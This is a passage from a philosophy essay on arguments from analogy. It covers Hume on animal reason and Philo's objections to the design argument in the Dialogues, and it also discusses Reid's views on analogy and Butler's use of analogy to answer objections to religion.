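One objection is that Hume assumes the likeness he is supposed to establish. Two creatures can do the same thing in different ways. A migrating bird and a ship's navigator both find their way across an ocean, but only the navigator uses a chart and arithmetic. Inferring from their success that their minds work alike assumes that there is only one way to navigate. One of Hume's rules in the *Treatise* does say that the same effect never arises except from the same cause, but this is much too strong as a rule about minds.

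Hume gives a counterexample himself. He says that a bird chooses the place and materials for her nest, and sits on her eggs for the right time, with all the care of a chemist in a delicate experiment. Yet he attributes this behaviour to instinct, and says in the *Enquiry* that practice improves it little or not at all. Çelik, in *The Role of Animal Reason in Hume’s Ethics*, is harsher about his evidence in general. She thinks interpreters have paid so little attention to his views on animal reason because his observations are deficient and his analogies poor, though her main concern is his use of animals in moral theory.

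Hume's best reply is that he can compare how actions change with experience, rather than single actions. Old animals avoid dangers that young ones blunder into, and the dog comes to fear a new signal when beatings follow that one instead. A child's fear of candles changes with experience in the same way, but nest-building doesn't. A pattern of learning is better evidence of a shared mechanism than one clever act, because fewer mechanisms could produce it.

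The reply doesn't settle the matter. A person who did argue from the uniformity of nature would also change his expectations when his experience changed, as the dog does. Hume can answer that most people have never thought about the uniformity of nature, and that they flinch from a fire too quickly to be arguing about it. Custom is therefore probably at work in most of our everyday inferences, but a scientist who weighs evidence slowly may be doing something more. In the *Treatise*, Hume called the case of animals "an invincible proof" of his system. His weaker claim in the *Enquiry*, that it gives "a strong presumption, from all the rules of analogy", is about right.

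### Can a theory of belief tell good analogies from bad?

The other objection is that Hume explains why we believe things but not whether we should. He admits that prejudice comes from the same principles as our other judgements about causes. His example is the opinion that an Irishman cannot have wit, which people keep even while enjoying an Irishman's conversation. If a belief is only a lively idea, it's not obvious why the inference from frogs to people should be any better than that prejudice.

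Commentators disagree about what Hume meant by "reason". *Hume on Induction and the Faculties* reports that Garrett and Owen think Hume's famous argument is mainly about inference. Millican and Allison put more weight on reason as a kind of perception, though Allison agrees with Garrett and Owen about the argument. The disagreement matters to the objection because if "reason" is just a name for whatever in us draws inferences, it covers bad inferences as well as good ones, and tracing a belief to reason or to custom doesn't show whether the belief is sensible.

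Hume offers a standard for telling essential circumstances from superfluous ones. He describes a man who hangs from a high tower in an iron cage and trembles, although he knows that the iron will hold him. The height resembles the heights from which things fall, and his imagination responds to the resemblance. His judgement tells him that things fall for lack of support, and that the cage supports him. In Hume's terms, the height is superfluous here and the support is essential. To tell whether a circumstance is superfluous, we look for cases where the effect occurs without it. If we find one, the circumstance is not part of the cause, however often it has accompanied the effect.

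The *Treatise* lists eight rules for judging causes, two of which are especially useful for analogies. If different things have the same effect, the cause is something they have in common. If similar things have different effects, the cause is some difference between them. Fish, frogs and people are very different, but they all have hearts, and their blood circulates. Plants also have vessels full of fluid, but they have no hearts, and their sap doesn't circulate. This suggests that the heart causes the circulation, so we should check whether a new creature has one before extending the analogy to it.

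These rules are themselves products of custom, and Hume concedes that sceptics may enjoy seeing one habit correct another. The rules can't help someone who distrusts all experience. But the rest of us already rely on experience, which gives us a reason to trust a habit that has held up across many kinds of case over one that hasn't. The prejudice that Irishmen lack wit, for example, fails as soon as we meet a witty Irishman.

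Hume warned that such rules are "very easy in their invention, but extremely difficult in their application". His argument about animals illustrates the difficulty. A trainer can change a dog's experience and watch its behaviour change, but he can't remove its custom to see whether the expectation disappears too.

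## Why did Hume find the analogy between the world and a machine weak?

Many of Hume's contemporaries argued that the order in nature proved the existence of God, because a watch has a maker and the world is like an enormous, intricate watch. The main objections to this analogy in Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* are that the world isn't much like a machine, that nobody has ever seen a world begin, and that the world resembles an animal or a plant at least as closely.

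Hume doesn't speak in the book himself. Cleanthes defends the argument from design, and Philo, a sceptic, attacks it. Demea, who is orthodox, dislikes the argument because he thinks God is beyond human understanding. Cleanthes' pupil Pamphilus reports the conversation. In *Hume's criticism of the design argument*, Speaks (2006) says that Philo comes closest to Hume's own perspective, but that it is hard to know how seriously to take some of Philo's speeches, especially the last ones.

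### Cleanthes' argument

In Part II, Cleanthes asks his friends to look round the world. They will find it "one great machine", he says, made up of countless smaller machines whose parts fit together with astonishing accuracy. His argument runs:

1. Throughout nature, means fit ends, as they do in the things people make.
2. The things people make come from thought and design.
3. Similar effects have similar causes.
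4. So the author of nature is somewhat like a human mind, but with much larger powers, in proportion to the larger work.

Machines and houses are the source cases, the world is the target case, and having a mind as its cause is the projected feature. Hume had used the third line himself to argue that dogs reason, so he could hardly object to the argument's general form. If the argument fails, it must be because the world and a machine are not alike enough, or not alike in the right way.

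Philo restates the argument before attacking it. He says that order by itself proves nothing about design, because a man with no experience could not tell whether matter can arrange itself. Only experience shows that pieces of steel thrown together never form a watch, whereas the ideas in a human mind somehow arrange themselves into the plan of one. Cleanthes accepts this version, which commits him to arguing from experience alone and horrifies Demea, who had hoped for a demonstration.

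### How alike are a house and the universe?

Philo holds that evidence from analogy weakens in proportion to the differences between the cases. We are certain that a stone will fall because we have seen stones just like it fall. We should be less confident when we infer from the circulation of blood in people that blood also circulates in frogs, and less confident still that sap circulates in plants. We know that a house had a builder because we have seen builders make other houses. The universe is so unlike a house, Philo says, that we can only guess that it had a similar cause.

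Cleanthes replies that the likeness is far from slight. The steps of a staircase obviously suit human legs, so somebody meant people to climb them. Legs suit walking and climbing just as well as stairs suit legs. He allows that the inference to a designer is a little less certain for the legs than for the stairs, but denies that it is only a guess.

Philo's rule can't be right if every difference weakens the analogy. The universe is bigger than a house, but a watch the size of a cathedral would still have had a maker. In the *Treatise*, Hume himself distinguished essential circumstances from superfluous ones, and size looks superfluous here.

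Philo's more careful rule, which would have prevented the mistake about sap, requires new experiments after any change unless we already know the objects well. We know that clocks come in many sizes, so the enormous watch needs no new experiment. We have no such knowledge of universes, and we can't experiment on them to find out which differences matter. The analogy is therefore weak mostly because we don't know which differences are relevant, and Cleanthes can't fix this by pointing to more similarities.

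In Part III, Cleanthes offers a counterexample. He imagines that everyone on earth hears a voice from the clouds at the same moment, and that it gives each nation wise advice in its own language. The voice would be much louder than any human voice and would reach much further. By Philo's rule, Cleanthes says, these differences should stop us from inferring a mind, and we would have to accept that the wind might have whistled the speech by accident, which nobody would believe.

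Cleanthes then imagines a library of living books that are written in a natural language everybody understands and that reproduce as animals and plants do. A reader who opened one and found it full of reasoning and beauty would not doubt that the first of these books had come from a mind. He thinks an animal's anatomy is even better evidence of design than a volume of Livy.

Pamphilus reports that Philo was "a little embarrassed and confounded", and that Demea rescued him by interrupting. Philo had some reason to be embarrassed, because the example of the voice refutes the simple version of his rule. Something very unlike any human product could still be excellent evidence of a mind.

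But when we hear the voice, we can draw on long experience of sentences coming from people and never from the wind. Our experience of animals is different, because we see them come from parents who did not design them. The living library is supposed to remove this difference, but a reader from our world would bring his knowledge of ordinary books to it. Someone who had grown up there, and had only ever known books to come from other books, would be in the position we are in with animals, and it isn't obvious what he should conclude.

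The voice also suggests that the argument may not depend on overall similarity at all. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Arguments for God's Existence* notes, Cleanthes' speech captures much of what people informally feel about design, but there is still a question about how to construe it. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, construes the design argument as a comparison of likelihoods. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that we would observe what we do if the hypothesis were true. Let O be the observation that the parts of an eye fit together so that the animal can see, D the hypothesis that a designer made it, and C the hypothesis that the parts came together by chance. Then O favours D over C if

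Pr(O | D) > Pr(O | C).

Sober's formula does not include similarity. He can explain why the voice is convincing, because a wise speech is far more probable if a mind produced it than if the wind did. If this is the right way to read the design argument, Philo's long list of differences between a house and the universe does not weaken it.

A high likelihood does not make a hypothesis probable, though. In Sober's example, you hear noises in the attic. They are just what you would expect if gremlins were bowling up there, but that does not make it probable that there are gremlins.

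Sober also points out that the first of the two probabilities, that of an eye given a designer, is hard to assess because it depends on what the designer wanted and was able to make. A designer that cared only about stars would be unlikely to make eyes. We know roughly what watchmakers want because we have met people who make things, but we have no such knowledge about a maker of worlds. We could suppose that its aims are like ours, but that would be arguing from analogy again.

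### From a part to the whole

Philo also complains that Cleanthes judges the whole universe by one small part of it. Thought is only one of many causes in nature, along with heat, cold, attraction and a hundred others, and as far as we know it operates only on this planet. Philo sees no reason to make "this little agitation of the brain" the model for everything. He adds that we couldn't learn how a man comes into being by watching a hair grow. He compares Cleanthes to a peasant who thinks a kingdom should be run like his own household, though he finds the peasant's mistake more excusable.

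Hume's objection would be far too strict if it ruled out all reasoning from parts to wholes. A cook can judge a pot of soup from one spoonful, and Newton was right to conclude that the gravity that makes things fall on earth also acts on the planets.

The spoonful is a good guide because the cook has stirred the pot. Houses and watches are a poor sample of the ordered things in the universe, because they are the ones we made. Anyone who looks only at them will find that order always comes from minds. Newton could also check his extension against the motions of the moon and the planets, but Cleanthes has no similar check.

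Philo then argues, more convincingly, that even if thought were at work everywhere in the finished world, it would not follow that thought was at work while the world was forming. We must be very careful, for example, about inferring how a foetus feeds from how a grown animal does, since an adult eats with its mouth and a foetus takes its food through a cord. Cleanthes wants to draw a conclusion about the beginning of the world from evidence that all comes from long afterwards.

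### Only one universe

Philo's most famous objection is that we cannot infer the origin of the universe the way we infer the origin of a watch. Someone who buys a watch knows that a person made it, even without seeing it made, because people have seen other watches being made. Philo says that we can infer one kind of thing from another when we have always seen the two together, but the universe is "single, individual, without parallel". To infer its origin we would need experience of the origins of worlds, and experience of ships and cities is no substitute.

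This objection was almost certainly Hume's own. In the *Enquiry*, the narrator, whom readers usually take to be Hume, doubts whether we could infer anything about the cause of an effect that belonged to no known kind. If he is right, the design argument has nothing to start from, which is a more serious problem than a weak analogy.

Cleanthes answers that a quibbler could have raised the same objection to Copernicus, who held that the earth moves, by asking whether anyone had seen other earths moving. Philo interrupts that the moon and Venus are other earths, and we see them turn. We also see moons going round Jupiter and Saturn. He adds that Galileo took great care to show that the moon is like the earth, with a rough surface and no light of its own, before he applied the same arguments to both. Cleanthes has no other universe to compare with ours in this way. He answers that the likeness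 between nature and human art is self-evident and needs no proof, which Philo denies.

Swinburne (1968), in *The Argument from Design*, contends that none of Philo's formal objections is valid against a carefully stated version of the argument. I think he is right about the single-case objection. Whether a thing is one of a kind depends on how we describe it. The first pocket watch was also one of many metal devices, and the only universe is also a large collection of matter. Astronomers have seen only one universe, but they have good evidence that it was once much hotter and denser, partly from the faint radiation that fills space. They can infer this because physicists have tested the laws of hot matter elsewhere.

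We can sometimes learn about the origin of something unique if we have well-tested laws that apply to it. Philo was wrong to suggest that we would need to see several worlds begin. But Cleanthes has no tested law about minds that make worlds. Every mind we have observed at work has rearranged matter that already existed and obeyed regular laws.

Reid tried to do without such experience altogether. *Principles of Evidence*, a chapter from a later defence of theism, quotes his version of the argument as a syllogism. Its main premise is that we can infer design and intelligence in a cause "with certainty" from the marks of them in the effect. The other premise is that the works of nature bear such marks, and the conclusion is that they have an intelligent cause. Reid treats the main premise as a first principle, which people accept without deriving it from anything else.

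In *Judgment*, the sixth of his 1785 *Essays*, Reid argues that experience could not teach us to read such signs. We learn that smoke is a sign of fire by seeing the two together. But we never see another person's thoughts, so we can't have learned in this way that an angry face is a sign of anger. Yet an angry face frightens even a baby in its cradle. Reid concludes that we understand some signs of mind by nature. He adds that our best argument for the existence of other minds, that people's words and actions indicate intelligence, applies just as well to the works of nature.

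This is a serious reply to Philo, who has never observed any thoughts but his own. If he insists on an observed conjunction before he infers a mind, it's hard to see how he can know that Cleanthes has one. If our knowledge of the signs of mind doesn't come from comparing cases, it doesn't matter that we have observed only one universe, or that it is unlike a house. Kroeker (2024) argues that, for Reid, belief in an intelligent author of nature is instinctive but may also be rational, and that our beliefs about other people's minds likewise rest on natural signs that are both instinctive and rational.

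Reid's reply leaves open whether plants and animals really bear the marks of design. He admits that children attribute thought to lifeless things until experience corrects them, so the instinct can be wrong, and it may be wrong here too. Natural selection produces organs that suit their purposes very well without anyone planning them. If being suited to a purpose counts as a mark of design, we can't infer design from its marks with certainty. If the only true marks are features that only a mind could produce, Reid has to show that nature contains some, and he can't do that by appealing to instinct alone.

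### Animals, vegetables and spiders

In Parts VI and VII, Philo allows for the sake of argument that we may compare the whole world with something inside it, and asks why that thing should be a machine. He adds a principle, which he thinks is as certain as Cleanthes' own, that if the known circumstances of two things are alike, the unknown ones will be alike too. If we see a person's limbs, for example, we expect a head, even if it is hidden.

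The world is like an animal in that matter circulates through it, it repairs its losses, and each part works to preserve both itself and the whole. So perhaps the world is an animal and God is its soul, as many ancient thinkers believed.

Cleanthes objects that the world has no sense organs, no seat of thought and no single source of movement, so it is more like a vegetable than an animal. He also thinks the theory implies that the world is eternal, and he argues that it is young. The Roman general Lucullus was the first to bring cherry trees from Asia to Europe, where they now grow wild. If the world were eternal, Cleanthes reasons, somebody would surely have brought them earlier, and they would never have died out. Philo answers that great upheavals could have destroyed them, citing evidence that all the land was once under water for ages.

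Philo readily accepts the comparison of the world to a vegetable. Vegetables come from seeds, so by Cleanthes' own principle that like effects have like causes, the world probably came from something like a seed. A comet might be the seed of a world, scattered into the surrounding chaos by an older one. Or if the world is an animal, a comet might be its egg, left to hatch by itself as an ostrich leaves its egg in the sand. Demea protests that these are wild suppositions with no data behind them. Philo agrees, and replies that he has argued all along that nobody has the data to support any theory of how the world began.

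Demea then asks where a world could get the power to produce seeds, if not from a designer. Philo replies that a tree passes its order on to the next tree without knowing anything about it. He also reminds Demea that when he asked Cleanthes in Part IV what produced the order in the designer's mind, Cleanthes refused to go any further back: "I have found a Deity; and here I stop my inquiry." Philo claims the same right to stop at a seed. He adds that experience slightly favours the seed, because we constantly see reasoning creatures come from reproduction and never see reproduction come from reasoning.

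Philo's last example is a Hindu story, as he tells it, in which an infinite spider spun the world out of its own body. He says we find this ridiculous because we think little of spiders, but on a planet where only spiders lived, it would seem as natural as the theory of a designing mind does to us. He adds that Cleanthes will find it hard to say why order can't come "from the belly as well as from the brain".

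Cleanthes admits that he can't answer these difficulties on the spot, although he is sure that they contain some fallacy. He could say that the world is not really much like a carrot. It doesn't visibly take in food, and nobody has seen it produce another world. Philo concedes as much when he calls his own steps wide. But he doesn't need to show that the world grew from a seed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a clearly superior rival analogy can defeat an argument from analogy, and even an equally good one does a lot of damage. Philo counts four sources of order on earth: reason, instinct, generation and vegetation. If the evidence supports them equally and only one can be the origin of the world, then none of them can have a probability above 25%, and any sources we haven't thought of will bring that down further. (Mill later had his own method for weighing analogies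 that point in opposite directions.)

Animals and plants show the fit of means to ends too, and Cleanthes thinks they have more of it than any machine. His best defence, that the world resembles a machine in this one respect that matters, therefore doesn't help him. He could insist that animals and plants are themselves designed, but we have never observed that, and he has agreed to argue only from experience. I think this is Philo's most damaging objection, because it relies on Cleanthes' own principles.

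In Part VIII, Philo suggests another possibility, adapted from the Greek philosopher Epicurus, that doesn't depend on any resemblance. Suppose a finite number of particles have been moving forever. Nearly all their arrangements fall apart at once, but sooner or later they form one that can maintain itself. Its parts will seem to have been carefully adjusted to each other, because an arrangement with badly adjusted parts would not have survived.

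This matters to Sober's version of the argument because it compares the likelihoods of particular hypotheses, so the result depends on which ones we include. Someone who throws six dice gets six sixes about once in 47,000 throws. On Philo's hypothesis, nature throws all the dice again and again until the sixes come up, and then stops. That would take a very long time, but he supposes that time is unlimited. Natural selection is more like keeping each six and throwing only the others again, which takes about fourteen throws on average. (Evolution has no fixed target, so the dice show only how much it helps to keep partial successes.) An eye would be astonishing as the result of a single throw, but it's much less surprising after a long process that keeps small improvements. Philo didn't know of such a process, and without it his hypothesis explains living things poorly. But he was right that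 there are possibilities besides design and a single lucky accident.

### What kind of designer?

Philo has a different kind of objection in Part V, where he accepts the comparison with human makers and takes it literally. He first gets Cleanthes to agree that the argument is stronger the more closely the causes resemble each other, as well as the effects. He then points out what human makers are like:

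- They have limited powers. We can't infer an infinite cause from the part of the world we know, because that part isn't infinite.
- They make mistakes. The world has apparent faults, and we have no other worlds to compare it with. A peasant who heard the *Aeneid* read aloud, and had never heard another poem, could not say how good it was.
- They copy each other. A fine ship may be the work of a stupid carpenter, who followed a design that others had improved over centuries of trial and error. Many worlds may have been botched before this one.
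- They work in teams, so there may be several gods.
- They have bodies, they reproduce and they die.

Philo says that, for all Cleanthes can tell, the world is the clumsy first attempt of an infant god who abandoned it in shame.

Cleanthes disowns all these suppositions but says that they please him, because they all still include a designer. He is right that Part V doesn't undermine the inference to some designer. He can also deny that the designer must share every feature of human makers. If we find a watch, we infer that it had a maker but not that he had a beard, because beards play no part in making watches.

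This works for noses and old age, but it doesn't rule out several makers, since a watch might come from one person or a team. Philo compares this to a pair of scales with one pan hidden. When the visible pan rises, we know there is a weight in the other, but it could be a single lump or many small ones. A body is also harder to discard than a beard, because every maker we know of has needed a body to do the work. Philo's example of the ship also gives us a good reason not to infer that a maker is as impressive as what he makes.

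In Part XI, Philo makes a similar argument about goodness. If a house is dark, noisy and always too hot or too cold, we blame the architect, even if he can prove that moving any one door would make things worse. Philo considers four hypotheses about the world's first causes: that they are perfectly good, perfectly malicious, a mixture of the two, or neither. Because the world contains both happiness and a great deal of misery, it can't prove either of the first two. The steadiness of nature's laws counts against the third, a struggle between good and evil powers. So he thinks the source of the world is most probably indifferent to good and evil.

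This is a problem for Cleanthes, because he believes God is perfectly good, wise and powerful. He can strengthen the analogy by making God more like a human maker, but then God is limited and fallible. Making God less like us avoids this but weakens the analogy. Reid's first principle doesn't help either, because even a certain sign of intelligence doesn't show whether there was one designer or several.

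### The "remote analogy"

In Part XII, after Demea has left, Philo seems to change sides. He says nobody has a deeper sense of religion than he does, and that signs of purpose strike even the most careless observer. He quotes with approval the Greek physician Galen, who counted more than 600 muscles in the human body and thought nature must have got at least ten things right in each, such as its shape, size and position. That makes over 6,000 purposes in the muscles alone.

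But Philo adds that the dispute between theists and atheists is mostly about words. Theists admit that God's mind is immensely different from ours. Atheists can hardly deny that the original source of order is a little like a mind, since they admit that all things in nature are a little alike, even the rotting of a turnip, the birth of an animal and human thought. The two sides disagree only about how great the likeness is, which nobody can measure. Philo compares this to arguing about whether Hannibal was a great man or a very great one.

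Near the end, Philo says that natural religion may amount to the claim that whatever produced the world's order probably bears "some remote analogy" to the human mind. He asks what a religious man can do but accept this claim if it can't be made more precise, it has no consequences for how anyone should live, and the analogy doesn't extend to moral qualities such as goodness.

Scholars have read this concession in three main ways. J. C. A. Gaskin takes it as sincere and attributes to Hume an "attenuated deism", a belief in some sort of designer about whom we know almost nothing. Norman Kemp Smith, who edited the *Dialogues* in 1935, thought that Philo speaks for Hume throughout and that his pious remarks are mostly there to satisfy convention. R. J. Butler suggested that Hume regarded belief in a designer as natural, something people can't help having whatever the arguments.

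Butler's reading explains why Philo says that signs of purpose strike everyone. It also fits Cleanthes' remark in Part III that, when we examine an eye, the idea of a designer comes to us "with a force like that of sensation". But some people live perfectly well without ever having this belief, whereas nobody could live for long without expecting fire to burn. Cleanthes himself says that some people never ask where the order in animals came from.

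Kemp Smith is probably right about the tone of some passages, because open atheism was dangerous to a man's reputation. But Hume left the book to be published after his death, when he had much less to fear, and the concession doesn't contradict anything Philo has argued. Philo never denied that the world is somewhat like a machine. In Part II he said that the likeness supports only a guess, and in Part VII he said that the world is also like a plant. He can consistently admit a remote analogy with a mind, provided he also admits one with a plant such as a turnip.

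This makes Gaskin's reading possible too, but the belief he attributes to Hume is so minimal that many atheists could share it. Pamphilus closes the book by judging that Philo's principles are more probable than Demea's, and that Cleanthes' are still nearer to the truth. But Pamphilus is Cleanthes' pupil, and Hume doesn't say whether we should agree with him.

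## Where did Reid think analogy helps, and where does it mislead?

Reid thought that we often have no better way to judge unfamiliar things than by their likeness to familiar ones. But he also warned, in the chapter "Of Analogy" in the *Essays*, that people naturally think things more alike than they are. He accepted a cautious argument from the earth to the other planets and distrusted all arguments from bodies to minds. He most admired Joseph Butler's use of analogy to answer objections.

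### Life on other planets

Reid's argument about the planets rests on five resemblances between the earth and Saturn, Jupiter, Mars, Venus and Mercury. They all go round the sun, get their light from it and are subject to the same law of gravitation. Several turn on their axes, so they must have day and night, and some have moons that give them light at night.

Reid gave only "some probability" to his conclusion that these planets are home to "various orders of living creatures", but he was bolder in his preface. In Jonathan Bennett's modernised text of the essay, Reid's *Preliminary* (2006), he says there that the planets quite probably have inhabitants, though we know nothing about what they are like. He also asks what kinds of beings live on the moons and comets.

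In 1785, counting resemblances to Earth would have suggested that Jupiter was a likelier place for life than Mars. Jupiter clearly had all five of the resemblances Reid listed, since astronomers had watched it turn and had seen four of its moons. They had watched Mars turn too, but nobody found its moons until 1877. Yet Jupiter has no solid surface, and Mars is a much likelier place for life.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stebbing found Reid's argument "suggestive" because its conclusion was modest. Reid didn't claim that there were people on Mars, or even that every planet had life. A weaker claim can be much more probable. If, for illustration, each of the five planets independently had a 10% chance of life, the chance that all five had it would be one in 100,000, but the chance that at least one did would be about 41%.

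However, weakening a conclusion makes it more probable without improving the evidence for it. For example, it is certain that Mars either has life or doesn't, and we don't need any evidence from the earth to know that. Stebbing's point explains why Reid's conclusion is hard to fault, but it doesn't show how much his five resemblances support that conclusion.

Nobody has yet confirmed life beyond the earth. Probably the best evidence comes from Mars, where NASA's Perseverance rover drilled into a rock in an ancient river valley. In September 2025 the rover's scientists reported in *Nature* that the rock contains organic matter and specks of two iron minerals that microbes often produce on earth. Chemistry without life might also have produced them, so NASA calls the find only a potential biosignature. Other good candidates are Jupiter's moon Europa and Saturn's moon Enceladus, which have oceans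 under their ice. No sunlight reaches those oceans, so they lack one of Reid's resemblances.

Scientists still use the earth as their model for life elsewhere, because it's the only inhabited world they know. But they look mainly for liquid water, a source of energy and certain chemical elements. Of these, Reid's list includes only a source of energy, sunlight. Scientists also know something about why living cells need all three, so they have a reason to think the resemblances matter.

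The nineteenth-century Scottish geologist Hugh Miller pointed out that timing matters too. He accepted the old argument that the planets exist to be lived on, but thought it an open question whether any planet but ours was inhabited at present. Human beings have existed for roughly 300,000 of the earth's 4.5 billion years, so someone who visited at a random moment would almost certainly have found no people, but would probably have found microbes, which have existed for most of that time. Miller's point therefore greatly weakens the case for people on other planets now, but does much less to weaken the case for Reid's "various orders of living creatures".

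### Human bodies and animal bodies

Reid's general rule is that a conclusion drawn by analogy is more probable the more similar the things compared are in their nature. Its probability may be considerable if they are very similar and we have reason to think the same laws apply to both.

Reid's example of a good analogy comes from medicine. One human body is so like another that what cures or harms one person will probably do the same to the next. He allowed for exceptions, and some are serious. Penicillin, for example, saves most patients who need it but can kill someone allergic to it. Reid said politics also relies mostly on analogy, because human nature is so similar everywhere that peace, sedition, riches and poverty have much the same causes in every society. This claim is more doubtful, since similar people can live under very different institutions.

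Reid's example of a bad analogy comes from anatomy. Ancient anatomists seldom dissected human bodies. They dissected the four-footed animals whose insides they thought were most like ours, and made many mistakes as a result. Reid doesn't describe any of these mistakes, but a famous one was Galen's belief that people have the network of fine blood vessels found at the base of the brain in sheep and oxen. Galen gave this network an important place in his theory of the brain, but sixteenth-century anatomists who dissected human bodies found that we don't have it.

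This mistake also reveals a gap in Reid's rule. An ox is a good guide to whether people have kidneys but a bad guide to whether they have this network, yet the rule makes both inferences equally strong because the overall likeness between ox and man is the same. Reid's practical advice avoids the problem. He says we should never rely on analogy when we can get more direct evidence, which the ancients could have obtained only by dissecting a human body.

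Reid went further in his chapter on hypotheses, claiming that nobody had ever discovered anything about the inside of the body by conjecture, and that a thousand of the greatest minds, if they knew no anatomy, would not work out its structure in a thousand years. In a note, the editor of a nineteenth-century edition quotes the reply of Dugald Stewart, another Scottish philosopher, that this objection applies only to conjectures by people who know no anatomy. The editor adds that William Harvey's theory of the circulation of the blood began with a conjecture about what parts of the body are for. Reid was right that Harvey's conjecture needed observation to confirm it, but he gave too little credit to guesses that help an anatomist decide where to look.

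### Motives as weights

Reid's main warning is about analogies between body and mind. He thought no two things in nature were more unlike, so if analogies weaken as things become less alike, these must be the weakest of all.

He also explained why people find such analogies hard to resist. We perceive material things from infancy, but attending to our own thinking is difficult and comes late. So we borrow words for what the mind does from what bodies do. "Comprehend," for example, comes from a Latin word for grasping, and "deliberate" from one for weighing. Reid thought we borrow our notions of the mind along with the words.

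When we deliberate, we have motives for an action and motives against it, and we speak of weighing them. Reid doubted that anyone could name a more striking analogy between body and mind. Some philosophers argued from it as follows:

1. Opposing motives are like weights in the two pans of a balance.
2. A balance with equal weights stays level, and one with unequal weights must go down on the heavier side.
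3. So a person with equal motives cannot choose, and a person with unequal motives must follow the stronger.

Some medieval philosophers accepted that a hungry ass between two equally attractive bundles of hay would starve to death. The example is traditionally credited to Jean Buridan, but Sir William Hamilton, who edited Reid's works, could not find it in Buridan's writings. He suggested that Buridan's opponents might have invented it to make his view look absurd.

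The comparison depends on the unstated premise that a person contributes nothing to a decision except a place for the motives to act. This is true of a balance, which moves only when something moves it. But the philosophers were arguing about whether it is true of a person, so they could not infer it from the balance. Reid compared their argument to claiming that because a dead animal stays where it is when pushed equally from both sides, a living animal must do so too.

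The balance analogy also suggests that we can measure the strength of each motive before the decision, as we can weigh each lump of metal before putting it in the pan. The claim that we always follow the strongest motive is trivially true if "strongest" just means the one that wins, but often false if it means the one we feel most strongly, as when someone who badly wants another drink goes home. Reid made much the same point in a later book.

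Reid's criticism shows that the argument fails, but not that its conclusion is false. Someone who thinks that our motives settle what we do can give other reasons, such as how well we predict our friends' behaviour. A donkey that eats its hay when the two sides are equal does not prove that it has free will either, because a clockwork donkey could have a catch that always turned it left in that situation.

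Reid's evidence that the mind is active is weaker than he thought. He pointed out that all languages describe thinking with active verbs, such as "seeing" and "reasoning", and he held that whatever is common to all languages must come from a notion that all people share. But he also said that phrases about weighing motives are common to all languages. If those phrases can mislead us about motives, the verbs can also mislead us about whether the mind is active. Both are good evidence of how people picture the mind, but not necessarily of how it works.

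### Ideas as images

Reid blamed the same habit for a theory of thought popular among philosophers. When someone thinks about the moon, ordinary people recognise a mind, an act of thinking and the moon. Many philosophers added a fourth thing, an idea of the moon, which they said was in the mind and was what the person was directly aware of. Reid called ideas in this sense "a mere fiction of philosophers".

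Reid thought that philosophers who say we perceive things through images in the mind had reasoned from bodies, which he said affect each other only by contact and pressure. By this analogy, the moon is too far away to touch the mind, so something nearer must touch it and leave an impression. The word "imagine" makes the analogy more tempting because it suggests that there must be an image to look at.

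The argument assumes without support that a mind can think only of what is present to it, as a hand can press only what it touches. This assumption also creates a difficulty, because if a mind needs an idea to think about the moon, we still have to explain how thinking of the idea gives it any knowledge of the moon itself.

Philosophers had a better reason for believing in ideas than Reid's diagnosis suggests. People can think about things that are past, or that never existed, and it's natural to suppose that they must be thinking of something that exists now. Reid could reply that this still assumes an object of thought must be present to the mind. But as his nineteenth-century editor complains, Reid wrote as if every philosopher who believed in ideas took them to be separate objects in the mind, when some meant only states of the mind itself.

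Reid concluded that we should never trust arguments from a supposed likeness between body and mind, but he still used such comparisons. He likened the difference between being conscious of a feeling, such as anger, and reflecting on it to the difference between glancing at an object and looking at it carefully. This is consistent with his rule, because the comparison only clarifies his meaning, and his evidence is what readers find when they attend to their own anger.

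### Answering objections

Reid admired Joseph Butler's *The Analogy of Religion to the Constitution and Course of Nature* (1736). Butler, an English clergyman and later a bishop, wrote it mainly against deists, who believed that God made the world but rejected the Bible as his revelation. According to Reid, Butler uses analogy only to answer objections to religious truths, never as the proper evidence for them. He shows that an objection has no weight because it would count equally against what we already know to be true of nature.

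Historical Apologetics, a website on the defence of Christianity, gives the example of objections to God's character based on events in the Old Testament. A deist might say that a good God would never bring about the deaths of innocent children, as God does there. But diseases and earthquakes also kill innocent children, and the deist believes that a good God made the world in which they happen, so he can't consistently keep both that belief and his objection.

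A comparison can answer an objection even if it is far too weak to prove anything. Suppose someone says that a new drug can't work because nobody knows how it would. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. Aspirin gives us almost no reason to think the new drug works, and the two may be chemically quite different. But aspirin completely answers the objection, because it worked when nobody knew how.

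Even if a critic has never stated a general rule for aspirin to refute, we can still ask him why he accepts one drug and rejects the other, so the reply need not be an ordinary deduction. Philosophers call comparisons that appeal to consistency in this way a priori analogies, and *Two Unreceived Views about Reasoning and Argument* reports some consensus that they are distinct from deductions.

The two cases have to be alike in whatever the objection depends on. A deist could answer that God allows earthquakes but orders people to kill in the Old Testament. If ordering a death is worse than allowing one, the deist's objection is stronger against the Bible than against nature, and Butler's reply fails as it stands. The reply is also weaker against a cautious objection. If a critic says only that most drugs of unknown mechanism fail, the success of aspirin doesn't refute him.

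A further weakness is that the objector can also give up the belief that a good God made the world. We know that earthquakes kill children, but not that a good God is responsible, and an atheist will say that the objection is sound in both cases. James Mill came to think something like this. His son, John Stuart Mill, recalled that Butler's book kept James a Christian for some time by persuading him that it was at least as hard to believe that a good God made the world as to believe the Bible, but James eventually gave up both beliefs.

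A successful reply to an objection only restores the probability the doctrine had before the objection. If other evidence made the doctrine 30% probable and the objection lowered that to 5%, the reply brings it back to 30%. Reid seems to have seen this, since he recommended the method for defending truths "which have other evidence".

It isn't clear that Butler always kept within this limit. An old encyclopedia article, reposted as *Joseph Butler Part 3*, interprets him as arguing that if the precepts of religion are obscure in the same way as nature, experience provides no objection to them and "the balance of probability is in their favour". The second claim doesn't follow from the first, since a rumour may survive every objection raised against it and still be more likely false than true.

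Butler's chapter on life after death shows how easily using analogy to answer an objection turns into using it as evidence for a conclusion. He points out that caterpillars become winged insects and that we were once in the womb, so creatures can survive enormous changes in how they live. This fairly answers the objection that no creature could survive so great a change. But a caterpillar stays alive throughout, whereas a dead body decays, so the comparison gives us hardly any reason to expect that we will survive death.

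## How does Mill weigh resemblances against differences and unknown properties?

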